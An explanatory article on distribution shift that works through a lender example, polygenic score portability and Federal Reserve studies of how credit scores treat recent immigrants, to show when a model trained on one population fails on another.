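# Will a Model Trained on One Population Work on Another?

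## What it means for a learned rule to carry over

A predictive model uses facts already on record about a person to estimate something not yet known, such as whether they will repay a loan or return to hospital within a month. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, and an organisation then uses it on people whose outcomes are not yet known. Those people often differ from those in the past cases. For example, a hospital may adopt a risk score developed in another country, or a bank may use a credit score built on long-settled residents to assess recent immigrants. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers study this problem as *distribution shift*, which means any difference between the two groups in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes.

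A *learned decision rule* consists of the relation between inputs and prediction that a model learned from its training data, and the cut-off that turns the prediction into a decision. This rule has to carry over from the *source population*, the people whose data trained the model, to the *target population*, the people someone wants to apply it to.

A small example shows most of the difficulty. Suppose a lender records only whether each applicant moved house in the last year. In the source population, 20% of applicants moved. Movers default on their loans at a rate of 20% and everyone else at 5%, so 8% default overall. A model fitted to these data gives movers a 20% risk and others 5%. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%, so it refuses movers.

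The lender now opens in a new city, where 60% of applicants moved last year. In one version of this city, target A, movers still default at 20% and others at 5%. The rule correctly predicts that 14% of applicants would default if they all received loans. In another version, target B, everybody defaults at 5%, including movers, perhaps because people there move for new jobs rather than because they are short of money. The rule still predicts 14%, and the lender refuses the 60% of applicants who moved. By its own standard, it is wrong to refuse any of them, since their true risk is half the cut-off.

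### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the inputs and Y the outcome, and let Pₛ and Pₜ be probabilities in the source and the target. The joint distribution P(X, Y) can be factored in two ways. P(X) · P(Y | X) is the mix of inputs times the outcome rate for each input, and P(Y) · P(X | Y) is the overall outcome rate times the mix of inputs within each outcome class. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor stays the same between source and target.

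- **Covariate shift:** Pₛ(X) ≠ Pₜ(X), but Pₛ(Y | X) = Pₜ(Y | X). The mix of inputs differs, while people with the same inputs have the same outcome rates. Target A is a case of it.
- **Label shift:** Pₛ(Y) ≠ Pₜ(Y), but Pₛ(X | Y) = Pₜ(X | Y). The overall outcome rate differs, while defaulters in the target look like defaulters in the source, and repayers like repayers.
- **Concept shift:** Pₛ(Y | X) ≠ Pₜ(Y | X). People with the same recorded inputs have different outcome rates. Target B is a case of it.

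The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift when the outcome causes the inputs. Label shift suits predicting a disease from its symptoms, for example, because the disease causes the symptoms and can become more common while they stay the same.

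These categories overlap. If the overall default rate rises under label shift, the rate among movers generally rises too, so P(Y | X) also changes, although the new overall rate fully determines that change. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) uses "concept shift" more narrowly, only for cases where P(Y | X) changes but P(X) does not. That definition would exclude Target B, whose mix of inputs also changed. The wider sense is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a model on a new population, because populations rarely differ in only one respect.

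Covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, is the benign case. Assuming it for tabular data such as lenders' records needs justification. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in P(Y | X) as prevalent in tabular data, because such data leave out variables that matter.

### Why a held-out test is silent about other populations

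Developers usually check a model by setting aside a random part of their data, fitting the model to the rest and measuring its error on the part set aside. Zhang and colleagues explain that because the held-out cases played no part in the fitting, the error on them is an unbiased estimate of the error in the source population, the one the data came from. The estimate's precision increases in proportion to the square root of the number of held-out cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the check as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The check does not guarantee anything else, including performance in a different population.

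Suppose the lender has a million past applicants and holds out 200,000 of them. The test will show that about 20% of movers and about 5% of others defaulted, and that the overall rate was 8%, as predicted. These results are the same whether the lender opens in target A or target B, because the test uses no data from either city. A larger held-out sample would only make the estimates for the source more precise.

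Medical statisticians draw a related distinction between internal and external validation. *Internal validation* tests a model on data from the same source as its training data, for example by splitting a dataset at random. *External validation* tests the finished model on a new dataset from a different source. The people in that dataset may belong to the same population at a later date or to a different population, and only a test on the target population shows whether a rule carries over to it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling the two halves of a random split "independent" because, although no patient appears in both, both come from the same dataset. Internal validation also cannot reveal some failures. According to *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), the average predicted risk matches the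 overall event rate more or less automatically at internal validation, but the two often differ at external validation.

Rules that agree on the source population get the same score on a held-out test from it, so a good score leaves it partly open which rule the model has learned. If everyone in the source who moved house also changed their phone number, and nobody else did, a model that used number changes would score the same as one that used moves. The two would make different predictions in any city where people keep their number when they move. D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that starts the training. The models scored about equally well on held-out data but behaved differently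 on tests that departed from the training conditions.

### Ranking well and being right about the risk

With outcome data from the target population, researchers could determine whether a rule carries over, but they would still have to choose what to measure. The two most common measures can lead to different conclusions.

The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Of every 100 source applicants, 8 default and 92 repay, and 4 of the defaulters and 16 of the repayers are movers. In a random pair of one defaulter and one repayer, the defaulter gets the higher score 41% of the time and the two tie 50% of the time, so the AUC is 0.41 + 0.50/2 = 0.66.

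*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish several levels of it. The crudest compares the average prediction with the overall event rate. A more demanding level requires that among people given a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have the event. If movers and non-movers in the new city both defaulted at a rate of 14%, the lender's rule would still be right on average, but its 20% prediction for movers would be too high and its 5% prediction for the others far too low.

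*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains why one of the two measures can change while the other doesn't. AUC depends on the distribution of inputs given the outcome, P(X | Y), while calibration depends on the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X). Label shift leaves P(X | Y) unchanged, so AUC stays the same but calibration generally changes. Covariate shift leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, so a model that was correct for every input stays calibrated while its AUC changes. The table applies this to the lender's rule and adds a city where nearly everyone moved and another where label shift doubled the default rate.

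| Population | Moved house | Default rate, movers | Default rate, others | Predicted overall | Actual overall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8% | 8% | 0.66 |
| Target A | 60% | 20% | 5% | 14% | 14% | 0.65 |
| Target B | 60% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Nearly everyone moved | 95% | 20% | 5% | 19% | 19% | 0.52 |
| Default rate doubled | 23% | 35% | 10% | 8% | 16% | 0.66 |

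Where 95% of applicants moved, the rule gives every applicant the correct risk but ranks them barely better than chance, because nearly all of them have the same predicted risk. AUC can also rise when the rule is no better. If 40% of applicants had moved, it would be 0.68, higher than in the source population. Where the default rate doubled, the AUC is the same as in the source population, but the rule underestimates the overall risk by about half. Applicants who did not move now default at slightly over 10%, so the lender should refuse them too by its own cut-off, but it approves them all.

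Van Calster and colleagues give a real example of this. An external validation on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom compared two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Anyone choosing by AUC would have picked the model that selects almost twice as many men for treatment, based on overestimated risks. This is why *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) lists both the AUC and a calibration plot among the things a validation study must report.

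Van Amsterdam ties the pattern to the direction of cause and effect. Prognosis typically predicts an effect from its causes, so a change in the mix of patients should change AUC but not calibration, and diagnosis should show the reverse. His simulations behave this way, but that follows from how he built them. In published validations of cardiovascular models, he found that AUC did vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models, so this is weak evidence. Credit scoring resembles prognosis because the inputs come before the outcome, but an input can come first without causing the outcome. Van Amsterdam also describes a confounded case, in which a third factor causes both input and outcome, as smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer. When that factor shifts, both AUC and calibration can change. In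 credit scoring, moving house could easily be a confounded input.

### Same inputs, different outcomes

Suppose the lender in targets A and B has not yet made a loan in the new city. It has as many applications as it likes, but no outcomes. In both versions of the city, 60% of the applications come from movers. Since the lender records only whether applicants have moved house, the two sets of applications have identical distributions. Any calculation that uses only the source data and the new applications must therefore give the same answer in A as in B. But the default rate is 14% in A and 5% in B, so an estimate that is right for one is nine points off for the other. An estimate of 9.5%, halfway between them, is four and a half points off for both.

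More applications do not help, because they only make the estimate of the 60% more precise. More inputs do not remove the problem in principle either. If the lender also recorded income and age, two cities could still match on all three inputs and differ in who defaults. Zhang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every label flips, so that what used to be cats are now dogs, but the inputs keep exactly the same distribution and so cannot reveal the change.

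*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result. It assumes perfect knowledge of the source and of the target's inputs, and places no restriction on the classifier. The classifier's accuracy on the target can then be worked out if and only if this knowledge, combined with some assumption about the shift, leaves only one possible Pₜ(Y | X). Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided every kind of applicant in the target also occurs in the source. Label shift is another. The two can give very different answers from the same data. In a city where 30% of applicants moved, the default rate would be 9.5% under covariate shift but about 39% under label shift. Label shift assumes that defaulters and repayers each keep their old profile, so only a large increase in defaulters could produce that many movers.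 A lender might find the second figure absurd, and would probably be right, but that judgment would rest on what it knows about cities and loans, because the applications are consistent with both assumptions.

Inputs can occasionally rule out an assumption. In the source, half of defaulters and 17% of repayers had moved, so no mixture of the two groups could contain 60% movers. Label shift alone therefore cannot explain either A or B, but both A and B remain possible.

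Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, show that caution in this position can make predictions less useful. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one, and require the set to include the true label with a given probability for every class. They construct two targets with the same observable data and prove that any method that meets this requirement in both without target labels must return needlessly large sets in one of them. Their result is specific to such sets, but the lender faces a similar choice. Refusing movers is correct in A but turns away 60% of good applicants in B, while accepting them is correct in B but in A means lending to people at twice the acceptable risk. Han and colleagues note that their result applies only when nothing is assumed to link source and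 target, and that guarantees without target labels remain possible under covariate shift, label shift or some other stated restriction.

The lender can list in advance every applicant the rule will refuse, but it cannot tell from the model, the source data or the applications how often those applicants would have defaulted. In that sense, a model's behaviour on a new population is unpredictable. Saying that the rule will work in the new city means claiming that movers there default about as often as movers at home, and that claim needs support from outside knowledge or from loan outcomes. A few outcomes would be enough when the difference is this large, since among 100 movers with loans, one would expect about 20 defaults in A and 5 in B. To observe them, though, the lender would have to grant loans that its rule refuses.

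## Why the same inputs can mean different things in another population

Before the lender has any loan outcomes from the new city, it can ask why movers there might default at a different rate from movers at home. A reviewer can check a model for five common causes of failure. Proxies, unrecorded variables and differences in record-keeping can change P(Y | X), the outcome rate among people with the same recorded inputs. A model can also fail when P(Y | X) is the same in both populations, either because the new population has input values that the source lacked or because the source data fit more than one rule.

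### 1. A proxy loses its link to what it stood for

A *proxy* is an input that predicts the outcome because it is correlated with something else that matters. For example, length of credit history may reflect how much experience long-settled residents have with debt, but for immigrants it may mostly reflect when they arrived.

Geneticists have measured this problem closely in *polygenic scores*, which predict a trait such as height, or the risk of a disease, from a person's DNA. Researchers first run a genome-wide association study, which estimates how strongly each of many genetic variants is associated with the trait. The score then adds up a person's variants, each weighted by its estimated effect. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* explains that nobody knows which variants are the causes, so those in a score are mostly markers that "tag"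 a causal variant nearby. Tagging works because people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, which makes nearby variants correlated. This correlation, called *linkage disequilibrium*, differs between ancestries. According to Oselu, Isewon and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction*, it extends over shorter stretches of DNA in African populations, so a marker that tags a cause well in Europeans may tag it poorly there.

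Suppose a causal variant adds 1 cm to height in every population. In the source population, 90% of the DNA copies that carry a certain marker also carry the causal variant, compared with 10% of the copies without the marker. The marker therefore appears to add 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 cm. In the target population, the percentages are 50% and 30%, so the marker predicts a difference of only 0.2 cm, but a score trained in the source population still adds 0.8 cm. The biology is the same in both populations, but P(Y | X) differs because X contains the marker and not the causal variant. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* gives the general formula, in which a marker's effect equals the causal effect times a factor that depends on the linkage between the two variants and on how common they are. If the marker is itself the causal variant, the factor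 is 1 in every population.

Polygenic scores built on people of European ancestry lose much of their accuracy in other groups. Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, tested such scores in UK Biobank, a British health database. They measured accuracy as the share of variation in a trait that the score explains. Averaged over 47 traits, the scores kept 28% of their European accuracy in people of African ancestry, 31% in people of East Asian ancestry and 54% in people of South Asian ancestry. The preprint's abstract instead gives averages of 24%, 37% and 51%. Oselu and colleagues cite two earlier studies, of 17 and 245 traits, in which accuracy fell by about 80% in African-ancestry groups.

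Alemu and colleagues estimate that differences in linkage and variant frequency account for about 83% of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry, but only about 33% in East Asian and 25% in South Asian groups. The rest may come from causal variants whose effects differ, or from environments that change how strongly genes affect a trait. Scores for cognition and education transferred worst, keeping 12% of their accuracy in the African-ancestry group. The estimated shares of the loss come from a model and are not an exact division, and for some cholesterol measures the share exceeds 100%.

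Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, describe a second mechanism. They attribute much of the decline for height to markers that vary less between people in the target population, which leaves the score less variation to predict with. They are less certain about the role of linkage. They also re-estimated the markers' effects in people genetically fairly close to the original sample. The effects changed sign for 32% of the markers for lymphocyte count, a measure of immune cells, and for 10% of those for triglycerides, a blood fat.

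Population labels are a poor guide to where a proxy will stop working. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* reports that accuracy falls steadily as genetic distance from the training sample increases, with an average correlation of −0.95 between the two across 84 traits. Even among people of European ancestry in Los Angeles, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. But the strength of the trend varies. For scores that predict whether people start smoking, *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* reports correlations from −0.96 for the European-ancestry score to −0.33 for the African-ancestry score.

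These correlations describe group averages. Among individuals, Wang and colleagues found that genetic distance explained only about 0.5% of the variation in prediction error for height. For most of the 15 traits they studied, an index of neighbourhood deprivation explained more of the variation than genetic distance did, but still very little. A reviewer who compares only ancestry groups could therefore miss differences between rich and poor people within the same group.

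### 2. An unrecorded variable has a different distribution

Suppose default depends on savings, but the lender has no field for them. Among applicants with the same recorded inputs x, the default rate is then an average over people with and without savings:

P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) · P(u | x)

Here u is the unrecorded variable. P(y | x, u) is the default rate among people with inputs x and a given value of u, and P(u | x) is the share of people with inputs x who have that value. Suppose that among applicants with the same inputs, 4% of those with savings default and 20% of those without. If 75% have savings, the default rate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. If 25% have savings, it is 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 20% = 16%. Savings protect borrowers equally well in both populations, but a lender with a 10% cut-off should accept these applicants in the first population and refuse them in the second.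 In target B, the reason for moving may have been an unrecorded variable like this.

An unrecorded variable, U, can affect the inputs as well as the outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the distribution of U changes, P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change together, so neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the result. P(X, Y | U) stays the same, but nobody can fit it without data on U. The learned relation between input and outcome can even have the wrong sign. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rose with the input inside every population, but a linear model fitted to the pooled data learned that it fell, because the populations differed in their average value of U.

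In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) used real census data to train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job. They deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland. Using their method for dividing such a drop among its causes, they attributed a substantial part of it to a change in P(Y | X). When they added education and retrained the model, still using only West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

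Adding the missing variable therefore improved the result by up to nine points. Some of that gain may have come simply from giving the model a useful input, since education helps to predict employment in either state. The researchers also knew which variable was missing because they had removed it. A reviewer usually has to work this out from knowledge of the two populations.

### 3. Organisations record a field or an outcome differently

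Two databases can use the same column name for different things. In target A, 60% of applicants moved house and, as in the source, 20% of movers and 5% of others default. Suppose the local records miss half of all moves. Of every 100 applicants, 70 now appear not to have moved: 40 who stayed and 30 who moved. Their default rate is (40 × 5% + 30 × 20%) / 70 = 11.4%. The lender's rule assigns them a 5% risk, so the lender approves them all, although their default rate as a group exceeds its 10% cut-off. Only the record-keeping differs from the source, not how borrowers behave. Cai and colleagues list such changes in measurement error among the causes of a shift in P(Y | X).

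The definition of the outcome can differ too. One lender may count a loan as in default when a payment is 30 days late and another only after 90 days, so the same borrowers would produce different default rates. Reddy and colleagues describe a model that predicts which households receive food stamps. Each US state has its own eligibility rules, so identical households can qualify in one state and not in another. Oselu and colleagues note that health researchers differ in how they define a disease and find its cases. Lenders also usually see repayment only for applicants they approved, so their outcome data depend on past approval policy.

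Some inputs record another person's judgment, so they depend on when and where that person made it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The marks were informative in the training images but would be missing wherever the network examined a lesion before a doctor did. A fraud flag that one bank's staff add by hand could cause the same problem in a credit model.

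None of these works measures how much differences in recording or definition typically reduce a model's accuracy. Unlike a missing variable, though, these differences often show up in data dictionaries, application forms and collection procedures, which a reviewer can compare.

### 4. The target contains input values that the source lacked

A model can fail on people unlike any in its training data, even if the same inputs correspond to the same outcome rate in both populations. Its predictions for these people depend on how that type of model extrapolates.

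A decision tree sorts people by a series of thresholds and predicts, for each resulting group, the average outcome among its training cases. Everyone beyond the last threshold therefore gets the same prediction, while a linear model continues its slope. Suppose the source contains loans of one to four times the borrower's annual income, and the default rate rises steadily from 3% to 9% over that range. The linear model adds 2 percentage points of risk for each extra year's income and predicts 15% for a loan of seven times income. A tree whose last threshold is at 3.5 treats this loan like those between 3.5 and 4 and predicts about 8.5%. With a 10% cut-off, the lender would refuse the loan under the linear model and approve it under the tree. A scorecard, which adds points for each range of each input, behaves like the tree if its top range is open-ended.

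Random forests inherit this behaviour from their trees. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) shows that a forest's prediction is a weighted average of outcomes in the training data, so it cannot fall outside their range. In simulations for *Progression* (2024), which tested four methods on inputs far beyond the training data, the standard random forest did worst in every scenario. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) notes that linear models extend a trend beyond the data but fit less well within the range when the true relation is curved. They also extrapolate correctly only if the trend continues. If the default rate levelled off above four times income, the tree's 8.5% would be closer to the truth than the linear model's 15%. The source data contain no loans of that size, so they cannot show which model is right.

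Cai and colleagues tested a severe case with the census data. They trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under, most of whom were still in school, and applied it to the general population. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on more people of all ages.

Combinations of inputs can also be new. A source may include many 50-year-olds and many people whose oldest bank account is a year old, but almost no one in both groups. Comparing the range of each input separately would not reveal the gap.

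### 5. Several rules fit the source equally well

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many models that score similarly on held-out source data, as with house moves and phone-number changes. They distinguish this from a plain mismatch between populations, which should make two models trained the same way fail the same way.

A simple example is the standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case data determine only that difference, no matter how much is collected. A rate of 0.3 per day fits both β = 0.5 with D = 5 days and β = 0.4 with D = 10 days. The first pair implies that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 40%.

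In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank data to build 1,000 polygenic scores for eye pressure. Many genetic markers are nearly interchangeable because people inherit them together, so the researchers grouped the markers into clusters and varied which member of each cluster a score used. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but differed far more from one another on participants classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean that the scores ranked in the same order in both. The standard way of choosing markers did slightly better than random choice on the British participants and no better than random choice on the others.

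The correlation is low partly because the scores on British data were so close that their order was nearly meaningless. A developer who picks the model with the best held-out score has the same problem. The experiment also shows how underspecification and proxies interact. Interchangeable markers are alternative proxies for the same cause, and which one a model uses matters only in a population where the markers are no longer closely correlated.

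Later work supports the concern, though it doesn't repeat this design. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested large models pre-trained to make predictions from tables. On a home-equity credit dataset, their AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.74 in the source population and varied more widely under shift. But the models differed in their pre-training, so arbitrary training choices may not explain the spread. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations in medical imaging to show that differences between training runs increase the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. It does not test models on a new population. The 2020 experiment is more direct evidence about populations than either paper, though it covers only one trait.

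### Which causes the inputs can reveal

| Cause | What to ask | Can the target's inputs alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy loses its link | Which inputs predict only because they go with something else, and does that link hold in the target? | Only if the data also contain what the proxy stands for, or good evidence of it |
| An unrecorded variable | What affects the outcome, is missing from the data and could be more or less common in the target? | No |
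| Different recording or definitions | Do both populations define and collect each field, and the outcome, in the same way? | Sometimes for a field, never for the outcome |
| New input values | Which people in the target have values or combinations that the source lacked? | Yes |
| Several rules fit the source | Do retrained versions of the model disagree about people in the target? | They can reveal disagreement, but not which version is right |

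Retrained models that agree may still share an error. Every version of the lender's model would predict a 20% risk for movers in target B, because they all learned from the same source.

Changes in the inputs can be a sign of a hidden change, since an unrecorded variable may affect them too, but unchanged inputs are not evidence that nothing hidden has changed. Moves missing from the records are also hard to spot. In target A, the records would show that 30% of applicants had moved, which is plausible for a city.

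Genetics is an unusually favourable case because researchers can measure linkage and variant frequencies in the target population from DNA alone. Alemu and colleagues used these measurements to predict how much accuracy the European scores should keep, assuming that causal variants had the same effects and that genes mattered equally in every group. For people of African ancestry they predicted 36%, fairly close to the 28% they observed. For East Asian ancestry they predicted 79% and observed 31%, and for South Asian ancestry they predicted 87% and observed 54%. Even with detailed data on how the proxies worked, the predictions accounted for most of the loss in one group and only a small part of it in the other two. A lender usually has less information, because the records of both populations often omit what a credit input stands for, such as savings or the reason for a move.

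## Credit scores and people from other countries

Lenders score people from other countries in two situations. An immigrant may apply for credit in the country they have moved to, where the lender's model was built mostly on the records of long-settled residents. Or a lender may take its scorecard into a new country, or use a single scorecard in several. Immigrants borrow from the same lenders and under the same laws as their neighbours, so they differ in the data mainly because their local record is short. When a lender uses a scorecard in another country, the lenders, laws, record-keeping and overall default rate there can all differ. Success in one situation is therefore weak evidence of success in the other.

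### Immigrants repaid better than their scores implied

US credit files do not show where a person was born, so a lender cannot easily check how well a score works for immigrants. For the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, linked credit files to Social Security records. They took a nationally representative sample of 301,536 anonymous files from June 2003, held by the credit bureau TransUnion. The Social Security Administration, which asks for a birthplace when people apply for a Social Security card, supplied personal details for most of the sample. A second copy of the files, from December 2004, showed who had fallen seriously behind in the meantime, for example by being 90 days late on a payment. Staff counted someone as a recent immigrant if they were at least 30 and had applied for a Social Security card in the previous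 ten years.

Within every group, people with higher scores fell seriously behind on payments less often, so the scores ranked immigrants by risk. But recent immigrants fell behind less often than other people with the same scores, which means the scores were miscalibrated and overstated their risk. The difference remained after staff allowed for other personal characteristics, where people lived and an estimate of their income.

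The data cover repayment only by people who had obtained credit. If lenders approved low-scoring immigrants only when other evidence favoured them, such as a steady job, those immigrants would have repaid better than the ones lenders refused. The 18 months were also fairly good economic times, so immigrants might lose some of their advantage in a recession if they were the first to lose their jobs. Neither point explains away the result, but a lender could not assume that every immigrant it now refuses would repay as well as those in the sample.

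### What a short file does to a score

To find the cause, the staff needed to see how a score treats each input. Commercial models are secret, so the staff built their own by following the industry's usual steps, choosing from 312 facts that TransUnion calculates for each file. They ended up with three scorecards, one for people with at most two accounts, one for people with more accounts and no serious payment problems (the "clean" scorecard), and one for people with more accounts and a record of such problems. They then converted the scores to ranks, so that a score of 50 is the middle of the population.

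According to the Federal Reserve, recent immigrants ranked 5.9 points lower on average. Relatively few of them had a record of serious payment problems, which raised their average by 3.6 points. Differences within the clean scorecard lowered it by 8.5 points. One input, the average age of the accounts in the file, was responsible for 5.8 of those points, and the number of recent credit applications for another 1.2.

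Staff also removed account age from the clean scorecard and refitted it. The average rank of recent immigrants rose by 6.7 points and that of people under 30 by 5.4 points. But account age is one of the better predictors of repayment for the population as a whole, so removing it makes the scorecard's predictions less accurate.

In 2010 Federal Reserve economists published the full weights of a later version of these scorecards, which makes it possible to calculate the effect on one applicant. Each range of each input earns a number of points, and the points add up to the logarithm of the odds that a person will repay well:

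ln(P(good) / P(bad)) = constant + sum of points

A difference of d points therefore multiplies the odds of good repayment by eᵈ. On the clean scorecard, an average account age of 0 to 9 months earns 0.00 points and one of 110 to 152 months earns 1.49. The odds for someone with the older accounts are therefore about 4.4 times as good (e¹·⁴⁹).

Suppose a settled resident has accounts about ten years old on average and a 5% predicted risk of being at least 90 days late on any account within 18 months. Their odds of good repayment are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. An immigrant whose file is the same except that the accounts are less than ten months old on average has odds of 19 / 4.4 = 4.3 to 1, which is a predicted risk of 1 / 5.3, or about 19%. The table shows the same calculation for other account ages.

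| Average age of accounts | Points | Predicted risk, all else equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 months | 0.00 | 19% |
| 10 to 15 months | 0.44 | 13% |
| 16 to 33 months | 0.77 | 10% |
| 45 to 55 months | 0.98 | 8% |
| 76 to 84 months | 1.34 | 6% |
| 110 to 152 months | 1.49 | 5% |
| 225 months or more | 1.69 | 4% |

A lender with a 10% cut-off would refuse this applicant in the first two rows and narrowly accept them in the third, where the unrounded figure is 9.8%. About half the penalty is gone once the average account age reaches 16 months, but that can take much longer than 16 months because every new account lowers the average. Someone who opened one account on arrival, another a year later and a third this month has an average account age of only 12 months after two years in the country.

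In practice, other inputs usually differ too. The same scorecard gives 0.68 points more to someone whose card limits total $14,500 to $23,499 than to someone whose limits total less than $2,500. It subtracts 0.26 points for four or five recent applications. An immigrant with new accounts, low limits and several recent applications could therefore be 1.49 + 0.68 + 0.26 = 2.43 points behind the settled resident, which raises a 5% risk to 37%. All three differences arise partly because the immigrant had to start a credit record from nothing.

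There is good reason to score short credit files cautiously. The scorecard gives 2.70 points to anyone who has never made a late payment, whether their file covers nine months or fifteen years, and account age helps to distinguish between the two.

But most of the people with short files in a model's training data are young. On the clean scorecard, half of those under 30 had an average account age below 34 months, compared with about 4% of people in their forties and 1% of those aged 62 or over. Recent immigrants have files like those of young people, who tend to repay poorly, but immigrants do not repay like young people. The Federal Reserve traces the error to this resemblance between the files. The model gives a short file the same weight for a 45-year-old who arrived last year as for a 22-year-old with a first credit card.

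### Why correcting for age made matters worse

If account age hurts immigrants because it makes them look young, removing the influence of age from the model seems like a natural fix. Federal Reserve staff tried this by refitting the 2010 model on people aged 32 to 61, on people aged 40 and over, and on everyone, each time with separate adjustments for the borrower's age. They then scored the whole sample as if everyone were the same age. An input that predicted repayment only because it stood in for age would lose nearly all its weight in such a model.

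Account age carried more weight in the three age-neutral models than in the original. In the original, an account age of 110 to 152 months, the most common range among people aged 62 or over, earned 0.72 points more than an account age of 16 to 33 months, the most common range among people under 30. In all the age-neutral models, the difference was about 0.97 points. In terms of odds, the advantage of the longer record grew from a factor of 2.1 to 2.6. The average rank of recent immigrants, which was already too low for how well they repaid, fell by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

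The standard formula for a regression that leaves out a variable helps to explain this:

b(without age) = b(with age) + g × d

Here b is the effect of having older accounts, g is the effect of a person's own age among people with equally old accounts, and d measures how much people's age tends to rise with the age of their accounts. The formula is exact for linear models but only a guide for a scorecard. The published figures give 0.72 = 0.97 + g × d, so g × d is −0.25. Older people have older accounts, so d is positive and g must be negative. So among people with equally old accounts and otherwise similar files, older people repaid somewhat worse.

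One plausible reason is that a two-year-old credit file is common at 22 but unusual for a 50-year-old who has long lived in the country, and who may have had trouble getting or keeping credit before. The original model groups the two together, which softens the penalty for a short file. Once the model compares people of the same age, it applies the full penalty to older people with short files. A 50-year-old immigrant, however, has a two-year-old file only because they arrived two years ago.

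Immigrants had therefore been gaining slightly from the effect that the correction removed. The Federal Reserve concluded that their scores were too low because their US files were short, not because account age served as a proxy for age. Adding a borrower's age to a model still doesn't distinguish someone who came to the US later in life from someone who lived there all along but started using credit late. That would require the date of arrival or the credit history from before it, and US law prohibits the use of national origin itself in credit scores.

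The weights in the refitted models changed by about a third, but no group of known age moved by more than 1.4 points in average rank. The refitted models predicted repayment about as well as the original. The 6.7-point rise after removing account age altogether is a better guide to how much that input matters to immigrants.

### Higher scores and slower access to credit

*Immigration and Credit in America* (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025) at first seems to point the other way, because it found that immigrants have higher credit scores than non-immigrants. The researchers used a 10% sample of TransUnion's files from 2000 to 2024. To identify likely immigrants, they relied on when people received their Social Security numbers. The government issued the numbers in sequence until 2011, so the first five digits show roughly when a person received one, and people who received one at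 21 or older are mostly immigrants. TransUnion did the matching, so the researchers never saw the numbers. Their sample contains 6.1 million people born between 1975 and 1987, of whom 344,261 appear to have immigrated between the ages of 21 and 29.

The July 2025 version puts immigrants' lead at 20 to 35 points as soon as they enter the credit market. The December 2025 version compares people of the same age in the same postal area and finds a lead of 27 points at age 30 that widens later. In the earlier version, Cookson and colleagues give simple averages at age 30 of 660.7 for immigrants and 626.1 for non-immigrants, on a scale where lenders treat scores above 660 as "prime". Fewer immigrants than non-immigrants had a score by 30, so the immigrants with scores might have been unusually creditworthy. But by age 40 almost everyone in both groups had a score, and the gap was slightly larger,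 at 39 points.

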